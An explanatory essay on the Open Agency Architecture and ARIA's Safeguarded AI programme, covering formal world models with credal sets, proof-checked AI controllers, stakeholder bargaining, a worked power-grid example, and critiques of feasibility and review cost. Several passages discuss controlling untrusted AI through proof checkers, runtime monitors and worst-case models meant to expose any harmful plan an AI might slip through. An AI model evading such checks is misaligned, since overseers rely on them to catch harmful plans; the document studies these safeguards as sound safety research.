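# The Open Agency Architecture: a proposal for safe AI built on formal world models and stakeholder bargaining

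## What the proposal is and how its parts fit together

The Open Agency Architecture is a proposal for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without trusting them. AI systems help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and stakeholders state their demands in the language of that model. Other AI systems then search for a plan and a proof that it stays within agreed limits, and the stakeholders decide whether to carry it out for a fixed period. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, published the proposal in a December 2022 post titled *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

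Dalrymple was answering a question he had posed earlier about how best to build an AI system that helps people "ethically end the acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks worse than those they already face. The acute risk period is when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.

That question does not involve an AI that fully shares human values. In the comments under the post, Dalrymple wrote that he would prefer to trust AIs as something like virtuous moral agents, but was afraid that nobody would manage this before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do). The architecture is therefore a stopgap, meant to prevent the worst outcomes while people work on the harder problem. He was willing to accept the criticism that it "routes around" the central problem, if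 that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

The name and many of the high-level ideas come from the researcher Eric Drexler, according to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* contributed the division of labour, in which some AI systems propose plans, others help people judge them, and others carry out the chosen plan as tasks with budgets and deadlines, so that no single opaque agent does everything. Dalrymple added the formal world model, the proofs and the bargaining.

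Most of the detail is in three documents. The 2022 post, presented as an early draft, describes the whole architecture part by part. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned the idea into the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). That thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which operators deploy an AI system only after a checker has accepted a proof that the system meets its specification. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's current director, rebuilt the thesis around tools for AI-assisted modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

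### Policies, models and proofs

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Anyone can read a thermostat's policy of switching the heating on below 19 degrees. The policies here are mostly neural networks, which have far too many parameters for a person to follow.

Engineers usually produce such policies by reinforcement learning. A training program runs the policy in an environment, often a simulated one, scores what happens with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. After enough rounds, the policy may be very good at earning reward, using methods that nobody gave it and that its engineers may not understand.

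A world model is a description of how some part of the world can change. In Kolly and Segerie's account, it consists of a set of states the world could be in, a function that gives the partial view of each state that the system's sensors would provide, and a rule that takes a state and an action and returns the possible next states. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The model is *formal* if it is precise enough for a computer to prove statements about its trajectories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes a wider family of such approaches, requires only that the model include the effects that bear on the safety specification, the formal statement of what must not happen. The detail needed depends on that specification and on where people will use the system.

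Formal verification means proving that a system has some property in every case the model allows. Most safety testing of AI works by sampling instead: evaluators put a finite set of questions to a system, look at the answers, and estimate how often something unsafe comes out. A bad result is informative. A clean one, Dalrymple argues in the 2024 thesis, gives very little confidence about prompts outside the set, and users can combine and chain models in many more ways than any evaluator can try. The guarantee he wants instead has this form:

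for every condition C in I, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given that the system starts in C) ≤ p

Here I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions in the place of deployment, and p is a small probability, which people have agreed to accept. Evidence for such a claim can be a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check regardless of how the evidence was found. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching, because the checker rejects any faulty proof it submits.

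A proof of this kind is always about the model, and whether it also holds for the world depends on how well the model fits it.

### Why learning, planning and acting are separate

The post describes three top-level activities: learning a world model from scientific data while eliciting from people what they want, planning based on that model and those wishes, and acting in real time. An ordinary neural network trained end to end does all three together, so when it misbehaves it is hard to tell whether the cause was a wrong model of the world, a wrong objective, or just bad luck.

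Dalrymple's example of the separation is MuZero, the system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learns a model of how its environment behaves and chooses its moves by looking ahead in that model. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Dalrymple concludes that the most effective capabilities don't always come from a generic black box.

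That point about performance is fair but limited. MuZero's model converts a board position into a hidden internal state, which training shapes for accurate planning, regardless of whether a person could understand it. Dalrymple acknowledges this and calls his own version of the hypothesis more speculative because of it. MuZero could also learn by losing real games, as many as its developers chose to run, but an AI that manages something people depend on can't learn by failing at it.

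Dalrymple gives his stronger argument for the separation in his replies to anticipated questions. A useful neural network will always contain more than its users can understand, so he would force everything learned about the world through human understanding before it has large effects. People leave out whatever they can't follow, and the planner works from what remains. He thinks this is feasible for world models but hopeless for policies, so people read the model and a machine checks the policy. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but the best play is beyond anyone's comprehension.

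In the post, the formal world model is the central planning system's only source of information. The system can be extremely capable at reasoning about the world people have described to it, but it has no other model of the world. The 2024 thesis makes the same division by capability. Its modelling assistants are roughly human-level, while the AI used to train the controller and find the proofs could be far stronger.

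### From an agenda to a running system

Suppose the operator of a regional electricity grid wants an AI controller that decides, minute by minute, how much each generator produces and when each battery charges or discharges. Supply has to match demand continuously, or the frequency drifts away from 50 hertz and equipment starts to disconnect. Households, a steelworks and battery owners all have an interest in how the controller behaves. This example is close to the programme's intended uses. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists real-time power dispatch as a possible application, and the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still lists energy grid balancing as a target domain.

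Work begins with an agenda-setting system, where representatives of the parties turn their differing principles and hopes into an agreed list of issues to negotiate. On the grid, the list might include blackouts, prices, battery wear, and who loses power first when there isn't enough. Kolly and Segerie also give this system the more technical job of recommending which physical phenomenon or demand to formalise next.

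The modellers come next. They are AI services that take in real-world data and human ideas and return pieces of a formal model. Their output is purely descriptive. For the grid, they would write down how lines heat up under load, how fast a gas turbine can change its output, and how demand follows the weather. People check the proposals, and Dalrymple hopes to reduce the human work to something like code review. Some modellers instead generate trajectories that the current model permits but a person would find very surprising. If the model allows a battery to discharge for nine hours at full power, an engineer will notice the error and someone will fix the equation.

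The model doesn't use a single probability where nobody has a basis for one. Past weather supports a probability for a windless week in January, but there may be no such basis for the chance that a new type of inverter (the device that connects a battery to the grid) malfunctions during a fault. For cases like the inverter, Dalrymple replaces the single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a convex set of distributions. He calls this style of model "infra-Bayesian", and in practice it means that a policy has to do acceptably well under every distribution in the set.

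All these pieces go into a version-control system, software of the kind programmers use to track changes to shared code. It accepts proposed edits and reviews, and stores the current model with a record of who has approved what. It also records where one party defers to another's expertise and where parties have agreed to disagree, so the steelworks and the operator can keep rival accounts of how a furnace responds to a voltage dip without delaying everyone else.

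Elicitors are AI services that translate what people say they want into formal statements in the language of the world model, much as modellers do with facts. Suppose the households say they don't want to lose power in winter. An elicitor proposes that, between November and March, the probability that any home goes without power for more than an hour must stay below one in a thousand. Another elicitor then looks for trajectories that satisfy the statement but that people would hate, and finds a winter in which the controller cuts off the same village for 59 minutes every evening. The households then rewrite their demand. The 2024 thesis gives a more general sample specification, which requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

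Demands have their own version-control system because they depend on the model, which keeps changing. For example, if the modellers split "home" into homes with and without a battery in the garage, the old demand doesn't specify whether a home running on its own battery counts as being without power. The system uses the revised model to restate existing demands in the new terms, a step that Dalrymple compares to a rebase in programming.

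Reinforcement learning uses the world model and the formal preferences to train policies. The training runs under many different weightings of those preferences, so it produces a collection of candidates. One candidate for the grid keeps prices low and uses the batteries heavily, while another holds more charge in reserve and costs everyone a little more. In Kolly and Segerie's account, pretrained language models supply initial ideas so that the search doesn't start from nothing.

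During training, a verified simulator takes in the current policy and returns simulated runs that go as badly as the model allows. In one such run, the cable to the neighbouring region fails on the coldest evening, when there is no wind and the batteries are nearly empty. The policy trains on these runs too. This resembles ordinary adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that make a system fail, but the simulator provides formal guarantees because it uses branch and bound. This algorithm divides the possible situations into regions and computes a limit on how bad things can get in each one. It sets aside the regions where that limit is already acceptable and divides the others further. An AI can suggest which region to divide next. Poor suggestions waste computing time, but they can't make the algorithm accept a false bound. Dalrymple relies on this property wherever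 he needs a powerful AI to help with checking.

The bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain or lose from each candidate policy and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Many policies can meet this condition, so the solver also needs a rule for dividing the gains. It may select a lottery between policies, in which case the draw uses a publicly verifiable source of randomness so that the operator can't secretly rerun it to get a result it prefers.

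Before any deployment, the stakeholders go through a review process in which they receive reports on the proposed policy and on what is likely to happen without it. They then decide collectively whether to deploy it. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, or any procedure that a weighted majority prefers to majority voting. If the steelworks and enough others vote no, there is another round of modelling and negotiation.

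If the vote passes, the operator deploys a top-level policy, which works at a high level of abstraction to keep the computation manageable. It issues tasks based on estimates of the system's overall state. These come from many separate estimators, and the system combines their results so that one faulty or manipulated estimator can't do much damage. On the grid, the top-level policy might set a target for each district and leave each battery site to its own narrow policy, which reads the local sensors, acts for a short time and stops. The top-level policy sets the reward for each of these task policies.

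Descriptions of the proposal differ on how long the top-level policy should last. The 2022 post describes a possible limit of some number of decades, chosen by the founding coalition. Four months later, Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow policies. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to live with a mistake, and the shorter limit suits the grid much better.

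### The four assumptions

Dalrymple rests the plan on four assumptions. In plainer words than his they are:

1. Scientific sufficiency: AI systems and people can build a purely descriptive world model that is accurate enough to help end the acute risk period. A group of people can also understand all of it, in the sense in which people understand existing science.
2. Deontic sufficiency: there is a set of features of trajectories, understandable to people, such that keeping all of them within bounds makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Keeping them there is also achievable with technology within scientific reach.
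3. Model-checking feasibility: developers can train policies whose behaviour a formal algorithm can bound with high confidence, with AI guesses affecting only the cost of the check. This has to become possible early enough that a sufficiently powerful coalition of AI developers and governments would gain by switching to the method.
4. Time-bounded optimisation: developers can set up reinforcement learning so that a high-performing system works within a time limit and avoids locking in its own choices beyond it.

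Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the last assumption and considered all four quite plausible, at least compared with the assumptions of other long-term safety plans. Applying the method to the grid requires much weaker versions of them, because the Physics is in textbooks, operators already write down what must not happen, and the application doesn't have to end the acute risk period. Success there would be evidence for the method, but it would leave the first two assumptions largely untested at the scale Dalrymple intended.

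He also claimed that if any assumption is false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The case for trying relies heavily on this claim. It is easy to believe for model checking, because if no proof is found, nobody deploys anything.

It is less convincing for the world model. Suppose the engineers who review the grid model all share one mistaken belief about how the new inverters react to a fault. They approve the equation, and the resulting proof is valid for the model but not for the real grid. The modellers that search for surprising trajectories are there to prevent this, but they depend on a reviewer being surprised, and reviewers who all share the mistaken belief won't be. The same problem applies to a demand that nobody thought to make.

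Dalrymple's 2024 thesis adds a safeguard against some of these errors. Software would monitor the running system, compare incoming data with the mathematical model, and flag any divergence that might undermine the safety proof. This addition is sensible but hard to reconcile with the original claim, since the monitor can detect problems only after deployment. A grid operator with a reliable backup controller could probably accept that limitation. However, the system proposed in the 2022 post would build infrastructure on a planetary scale, and no one has described a backup controller for such a system.

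## Building a formal model of the world that admits its own ignorance

A proof about a controller holds only within the model it refers to, so the model has to cover what people don't know about the grid as well as what they do. Dalrymple achieves this by changing one part of a standard definition.

Write S for the set of states, A for the actions and O for the observations that the sensors can report. On the grid, the full state includes the temperature of every cable, while the operator has thermometers on only a few. In the standard definition, the transition rule returns a single probability distribution over the next state. In Dalrymple's version, it returns a credal set instead:

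observation: S → O

transition: S × A → credal sets over S

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so it has a worst case. A credal set with one member is equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution. At the other extreme, the set of all distributions over ten possible next states amounts to a list of what could happen, with no probabilities attached.

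To test a policy against a safety limit, a checker must find the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives the bad outcome. Averaging two distributions can't give a higher probability than both of them, so the checker only has to check the corners of the set.

### Two controllers and a storm

Suppose the grid operator's forecasters agree that the chance of a severe storm in any week is between 1% and 5%, but have no grounds for picking a number within that range. The operator has two controllers to choose from. Controller A causes a blackout in 0.1% of calm weeks and 10% of stormy ones. Controller B holds its batteries back for storms and balances everyday demand a little less well, so it causes a blackout in 0.3% of calm weeks and 0.5% of stormy ones. For A at the low end of the range, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%. The other three follow in the same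 way:

| | Storms in 1% of weeks | Storms in 5% of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.199% | 0.595% |
| Controller B | 0.302% | 0.310% |

A does better than B when storms are rare and worse when they are frequent. If the stakeholders have agreed on a limit of 0.4%, only B stays within it across the whole set, because A exceeds it once storms come in more than about 3% of weeks.

A planner who has to name a single probability for the storm might pick 3%, the middle of the range, which puts A at 0.397%, just inside the limit. A planner whose best guess was 2% would deploy A, because it would look slightly better than B (0.298% against 0.304%). Putting a probability distribution over the storm chance doesn't help, because only its average enters the sum, so the approval would still depend on a number that nobody had any basis for.

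If storms really come in 1% of weeks, choosing B out of caution causes about 50% more blackouts than choosing A would have. And if the stakeholders tightened the limit to 0.3%, neither controller would pass, and the operator would have to keep whatever it uses now.

### Why ordinary Bayesian models are not enough

In his replies under the 2022 post, Dalrymple recalls criticising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plan for provably beneficial AI on the grounds that no formal model can prove anything about effects in the real world. He later came to agree with Russell that good enough models are plausible, but thinks they probably have to represent Knightian uncertainty explicitly.

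A Bayesian model needs a probability for every hypothesis, and its guarantees usually also require the true hypothesis to be among them, a condition called realizability. Without it, more data can make the model's conclusions worse. Suppose engineers consider only two fault rates for a new inverter, one in 1,000 and one in 10, and think them equally likely. The true rate is one in 50, and they see 20 faults in 1,000 trials. Bayes' rule now favours the rate of one in 1,000 by about 26,000 to 1. At that rate they should expect only one fault, but at the other they should expect 100, which fits the data even worse. A credal set covering all the rates between these two would have included the true one, but the engineers would then have had to plan for as many as one fault in ten.

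A competent statistician would notice the misfit and add more hypotheses, which works for one inverter but can't work for everything. Kosoy and Pathak point out that realizability fails when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. The grid has such agents if the battery owners use their own AI systems to predict the controller's next action.

Kolly and Segerie add a practical reason. When scientific theories compete, modellers can include all of them in the set without deciding how probable each one is. This removes a subjective step that would be hard to automate and that stakeholders could easily fight over.

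### What Dalrymple takes from infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can't hold a full description of their world. A hypothesis in this theory fixes some facts and leaves the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

Dalrymple takes little from it besides the credal set. He describes credal sets as ordinary probability with the virtues of interval arithmetic, and notes that mathematicians have rediscovered them many times under names like "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". He also likes that they form what category theorists call a monad, which gives modellers a standard rule for chaining uncertain steps together. If they feed every possible outcome of one step into the next, the result is again a credal set. A simulation can therefore run for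 a thousand steps, mixing chance with ignorance, and still end with a credal set.

The order in which a model resolves ignorance and chance affects its results, a problem that Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists among its open questions. Suppose each week is stormy or calm with equal probability, and an inverter has an unknown flaw that trips it in one kind of weather but not the other. If the model determines which flaw the inverter has before it determines the weather, the inverter trips in half of all weeks, whichever flaw it has. If the weather comes first, the worst case can match the flaw to the weather, and the inverter trips every week. A transition rule that offers a fresh credal set at each step behaves like the second model, unless the modellers write the flaw into the state, where it stays fixed. The resulting error overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it, but enough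 errors like this could leave no controller able to pass verification.

Kosoy and Appel's theory also has a rule for learning from observations. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that each distribution μ in a hypothesis comes with a scale λ and an offset b, and the value of a payoff f is λ·E[f] + b, where E[f] is the average of f under μ. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the rule moves their value into b instead of discarding it. Without this, an agent that plans for the worst case can make a plan, observe something it had allowed for, and then prefer to abandon the plan. Dalrymple needs this rule less, because his checker judges a whole policy before anyone switches it on.

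He leaves out infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which the agent is part of the world it models and everything of value is some kind of computation. He finds it philosophically promising, and perhaps necessary for an AI that people could trust without limits. But he thinks that using it in a stopgap would produce situationally aware policies that pursue consequences of any scope. He would rather draw the line between controller and world by hand, with sensor readings coming in, commands going out, and explicit rules connecting both to the model. This is probably also easier to compute.

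It is unclear whether even the reduced version computes well. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation. Their roadmap called for a toy simulation based on the video game Super Mario, and then a smart grid. In a review about two years later, one of them reported that neither existed and called the lack of prototypes a top concern. A commenter who had studied under Kosoy said that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario might mean.

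Aryal and colleagues have since built a first proof-of-concept agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best available policy) than classical learners. However, it handles only problems in which each choice leaves later ones unaffected, and nearly all choices on a grid affect later ones. For example, the charge left in the batteries at noon limits what the controller can do at six.

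Kosoy and Pathak studied a similar setting. In each round, a learner picks an option, an opponent picks any distribution from that option's credal set, and the learner sees the outcome. They found a polynomial-time algorithm whose total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. It works when the options and outcomes fill round balls in ordinary space and the rewards and constraints are linear. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which introduced the setting, listed transition rules that return credal sets, the object in Dalrymple's definition, as a direction for future work.

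These results concern learning a credal set from experience. Dalrymple's modellers would write the set down themselves, so the hardness proofs don't rule out his plan. But the proofs do suggest that the resources needed can grow very quickly once a model stops being simple.

### Joining many models into one

Nobody could read or run a model of a grid that followed every molecule in every battery. Kolly and Segerie describe a model with several scales, in which each scale has its own laws and fine detail appears only where it matters. In their example, a model of a laboratory robot needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion if the robot is running a chemistry experiment, but can otherwise mostly ignore the microscopic level. On the grid, a battery's chemistry matters when the cells might overheat. The rest of the time, the dispatcher needs only the battery's charge and power limit.

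Different parts also need different mathematics. Cable temperatures follow differential equations. A gas turbine switches between discrete states (off, starting and running). Storms arrive at random, and the controller is a neural network. The 2024 thesis lists modelling languages to unify, including several families of differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems (which mix gradual change with sudden switches), Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving through a process) and probabilistic programs, a heading that also covers large language models.

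Dalrymple wants to unify these with a "meta-ontology", a framework in which modellers can define whatever things they turn out to need, rather than an ontology, a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world. He cites *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that people shouldn't build their own picture of the world into AI systems, because the world's complexity is endless. Ordinary differential equations are a small example of a meta-ontology, since the same equation can describe a cooling cable or a shrinking population of foxes. Dalrymple's framework would let modellers connect an epidemiologist's model to the grid operator's, for example to account for how a lockdown changes when people use electricity.

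ARIA is betting that category theory can provide this. Category theory studies objects and the arrows between them, with rules for combining arrows, and ignores what the objects are made of. Ammann observes in a 2026 thesis that electronic circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in this sense, so one framework could represent them all. At its most ambitious, the programme hopes for an equivalent of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician's blog post from one of the programme's gatherings, gives the simpler reason that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

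The comparison with Codd sets a high standard, because millions of people use databases without knowing any of the theory. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy estimated that three people in the world fully understood the original series of infra-Bayesian articles.

One piece of the mathematics has an obvious use. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, show how to certify components separately and combine the certificates. Their basic component is a Moore machine, which has a state s, a rule u that updates the state when an input i arrives, and a rule v that produces an output from the state. To certify one, an engineer chooses a condition φ for safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, and proves two things:

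φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

A safe machine stays safe if it gets acceptable inputs, and a safe machine meets its guarantee. Suppose three battery sites each guarantee to export at most 10 megawatts, assuming the dispatcher never asks for more. The cable they share is safe as long as it receives at most 30 megawatts. The three guarantees imply the cable's assumption, so the combined system is safe if every part starts in a safe state, and nobody has to examine all the parts at once. If the operator replaces one site with another that has the same assumption and guarantee, the rest of the proof still holds.

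Capucci and Myers prove a second rule that is relevant to models with several scales. If a detailed machine maps consistently onto a simpler one, a certificate for the simple machine carries over to the detailed one. Their framework also covers random processes and Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities engineers use to prove that a system described by differential equations settles down. The paper is pure algebra and leaves practical tools for later.

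CatColab is much easier to try. The Topos Institute, a research organisation whose UK branch ARIA largely funds, makes this browser-based tool for building models together. A user picks a "logic", such as one for database schemas or biochemical networks, then builds a model in it and runs analyses. The demonstrations on the Topos Institute's *CatColab* page include a simulated epidemic and a search for feedback loops in a model of a cap-and-trade scheme. Future versions will let users combine models written in pieces or in different logics, which is the feature the Open Agency Architecture most needs.

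ARIA's programme page lists 22 theory projects, of which seven have closed, including Kosoy's. Together, the 22 projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages. In May 2026, about a year and a half before the programme is due to end, Ammann still described determining the meta-ontology as an aim. The theorists have delivered useful parts, but not yet the common language meant to connect them.

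### What AI can do as a modeller

The proposal has always relied on AI to do most of the work of writing the world model, and the evidence that this is feasible has grown stronger. Kolly and Segerie suggested in 2023 that people had already built Microsoft Flight Simulator, that AI systems would one day write such programs quickly, and that a world model was only somewhat harder. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the AI evaluator METR, is a fair test of the claim about programming. An AI system has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests.

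Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The same model led the benchmark with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), and later models have probably passed that. The original programs are open source, so the AI may have seen some of them in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains the results, because models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

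In these tasks, the original program supplies the right answer to every test, however many tests are run. World modelling has no equivalent, because nobody can test a regional power grid on demand to find out what happens when two cables fail on the coldest night of the decade.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes having a language model observe an unfamiliar environment and write a model of it in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems that existing checkers can read. A checker would look for contradictions and counterexamples, and the language model would revise its program and try again. This is a research vision without results so far, and Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent. The checker can catch inconsistencies, but someone still has to compare the model with measurements, because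 a consistent program can describe the environment incorrectly.

### Can the model be accurate enough?

Scientific sufficiency, the first of Dalrymple's four assumptions, requires a model that is accurate enough for the job and that people can still understand. Kolly and Segerie add that it must run efficiently enough to be used for training a policy. The model doesn't need to cover all of science. Dalrymple expects the modellers mostly to consolidate what scientists already understand, with superhuman ingenuity left for the engineering. Kolly and Segerie think the model can start at quantum chemistry and ignore deeper physics, since a policy that has passed the check would avoid risky physics experiments anyway.

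Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a defence against dangerous AI, thinks even this is out of reach in the near term. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what a machine will do in the world. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, a prover would need data on the initial state of everything it models. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects proofs only about rough approximations over short periods.

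Steve Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe systems, replied that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together predict the result of every experiment outside extreme settings such as black holes and the early universe. This doesn't help engineers much, because nobody works out the behaviour of a transformer from particle physics. Engineers use approximations that suit the job, check them against measurements, and add safety margins for whatever the approximations miss.

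Omohundro argues more convincingly that a proof doesn't need a simulation. For example, if a spring pulls a weight of mass m back with force kx when it is a distance x from the centre, the weight's energy at speed v, ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant. This proves, without simulating the motion, that a weight leaving the centre at speed v₀ can never get farther away than v₀√(m/k), however long it swings. Omohundro adds that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems, because they can choose designs for which arguments like this exist.

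Whether this bound holds depends on what people know about the spring. Suppose its stiffness lies somewhere between k₁ and k₂. If the stiffness is unknown but constant, the bound holds with k₁ in place of k. If it can change from moment to moment, the worst case is a spring with stiffness k₁ on the way out and k₂ on the way back. Each half swing then multiplies the speed by √(k₂/k₁), and the swings grow without limit. The inverter whose flaw could depend on the weather poses the same problem. Real grids have damping, which restores a bound when the range is narrow enough, so modellers have to measure well and describe their ignorance carefully.

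Dickson's examples are strongest where the model has to include a person's body or mind. Many useful questions are narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make the pathogens on a given list, or that a cable will stay below its temperature limit, doesn't require simulating a person. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for the grid. It looks harder to defend for ending the acute risk period, because the model would have to cover people and AI systems that are trying to defeat the plan. Kolly and Segerie concede that it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

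They also report that Dalrymple agreed the model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the multibillion-pound particle accelerator near Geneva. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found this very implausible in a comment under their post, especially given the limits on computing power. He gave the example of a factory for making robots, designed by a superhuman AI. He thought proving such a factory safe was about the least the method would have to do to be useful, and he didn't believe it could.

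MirrorCode allows a rough check on the cost of writing the code. At $251 for 16,000 lines, AI-written code costs less than two cents a line, so a billion lines would cost about $16 million. Larger programs cost more per line and fail more often, but even if this estimate were a hundred times too low, the total would still be in the range of the collider's cost. The cost of writing the code is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt Dalrymple's figure. The costs of measuring the world, running the model, testing it against experiments, and having people review it still are. Greenblatt's objection about computing power also stands, and the prototypes he asked for would be the cheapest way to settle it.

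### When reality lies outside the set

If the grid model is wrong about something, the proof still protects the operator as long as the truth is somewhere in the credal set, but otherwise it may not. Controller B met the limit partly because the model put its blackout rate in storms at 0.5%. The credal set allowed for uncertainty about the weather but not about how the inverters behave. If the new inverters tend to trip together in high winds, the real rate in storms might be 5%. With storms in 5% of weeks, the overall blackout rate would then be 0.535%, even though the operator has a valid proof that it is below 0.4%.

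Infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove this problem. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the learner doesn't need a full description of its environment, but at least one of its partial descriptions has to be true. This requirement is much weaker than the one for a Bayesian learner, but people can still fail to meet it. Kolly and Segerie likewise write that the approach helps with known unknowns but leaves unknown unknowns unsolved.

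The obvious remedy is to widen the set, and a standard way to do this is to mix a small share ε of "anything at all" into every distribution. In the worst case, that share always brings a blackout, so B's bound rises from 0.310% to roughly 0.310% + ε. A limit of 0.4% leaves room for an ε of about 0.09%, or one week in 1,100 in which the model is wrong. Stricter limits leave less room. Under the sample specification in the 2024 thesis, which allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, people would have to be at least 99.99% sure that their model covers whatever might happen, and few engineers could be that sure about a new kind of inverter.

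Widening the set only where knowledge is limited makes more sense. Delgrange describes a warehouse delivery robot that finds a promising shortcut. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is more data. On the grid, the same approach would mean wide ranges for the new inverters and narrow ones for cables that engineers have measured for fifty years. Monitoring after deployment could catch some of the remaining errors.

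A commenter under Dalrymple's 2022 post pointed out that these sets of models must be wide enough that any harmful plan an AI might try to slip through looks harmful in at least one model, yet narrow enough that some useful policy still passes in all of them. The commenter argued that if this is possible, someone should be able to build a toy example that shows it working. Dalrymple agreed and said that building one was on his list. Aryal and colleagues' agent comes closest so far, but it falls short because its test problems contain no harmful plan that checking the worst case could expose.

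## Can people audit a very large model written by machines?

The proof checker protects the grid operator from faulty proofs but not from a faulty world model. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis therefore treats the model as the "root of trust" for the whole certification and requires teams of people to audit it. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds that as AI gets better at finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people have to vouch for both.

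### Small patches and many reviewers

Nobody could read the whole model, so people review changes to it. In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, each change is a patch small enough for one expert in the relevant field to understand completely.

Suppose a modelling AI reads the test reports on a new inverter and proposes a rule that the inverter disconnects if the voltage stays below half its normal level for more than 0.2 seconds. An inverter engineer receives the rule with the data behind it. The engineer can question the rule in a discussion thread attached to that part of the model, as programmers do in code review, and then approve or reject it.

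The version-control system records everyone else's position. The households know nothing about inverters and defer to the engineer. The battery owners think the delay is 0.5 seconds, so the record shows a disagreement. The credal set can include both values. Deferrals are riskier, because if nine parties defer to the same engineer, the record may show ten approvals when only one person has checked the rule.

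Ammann wants the software to store models as structured objects instead of text files, so that it could show which constraint is violated when two patches conflict. It would also keep abandoned attempts so that a reviewer can see what the modellers tried.

This would catch open contradictions, but two patches can be wrong together without contradicting each other. Suppose one expert approves a rule that rooftop solar panels disconnect when the grid frequency gets too high, and another approves a forecast of solar output based on years of weather data. If neither patch refers to the other, the software finds no conflict, and the model leaves out the moment when the panels on thousands of roofs disconnect at once.

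### How much work the review would take

Kolly and Segerie write of going through two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. Suppose each paper leads to one patch, and three experts spend an hour each on every patch. That makes six million hours, or 3,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Patches | Time per reviewer | Hours for three reviewers | Person-years |
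|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (one per paper) | 1 hour | 6 million | 3,000 |
| 2 million (one per paper) | 8 hours | 48 million | 24,000 |
| 20,000 (one per 100 papers) | 1 hour | 60,000 | 30 |
| 5,000 (a guess for the grid) | 1 hour | 15,000 | 7.5 |

At £100 an hour, the review in the first row would cost £600 million and take a thousand full-time reviewers three years. A group of governments could afford that, and a grid operator could afford the review in the last row. All four rows leave out the repeat reviews that people would have to do whenever a change to one part of the model alters the meaning of another.

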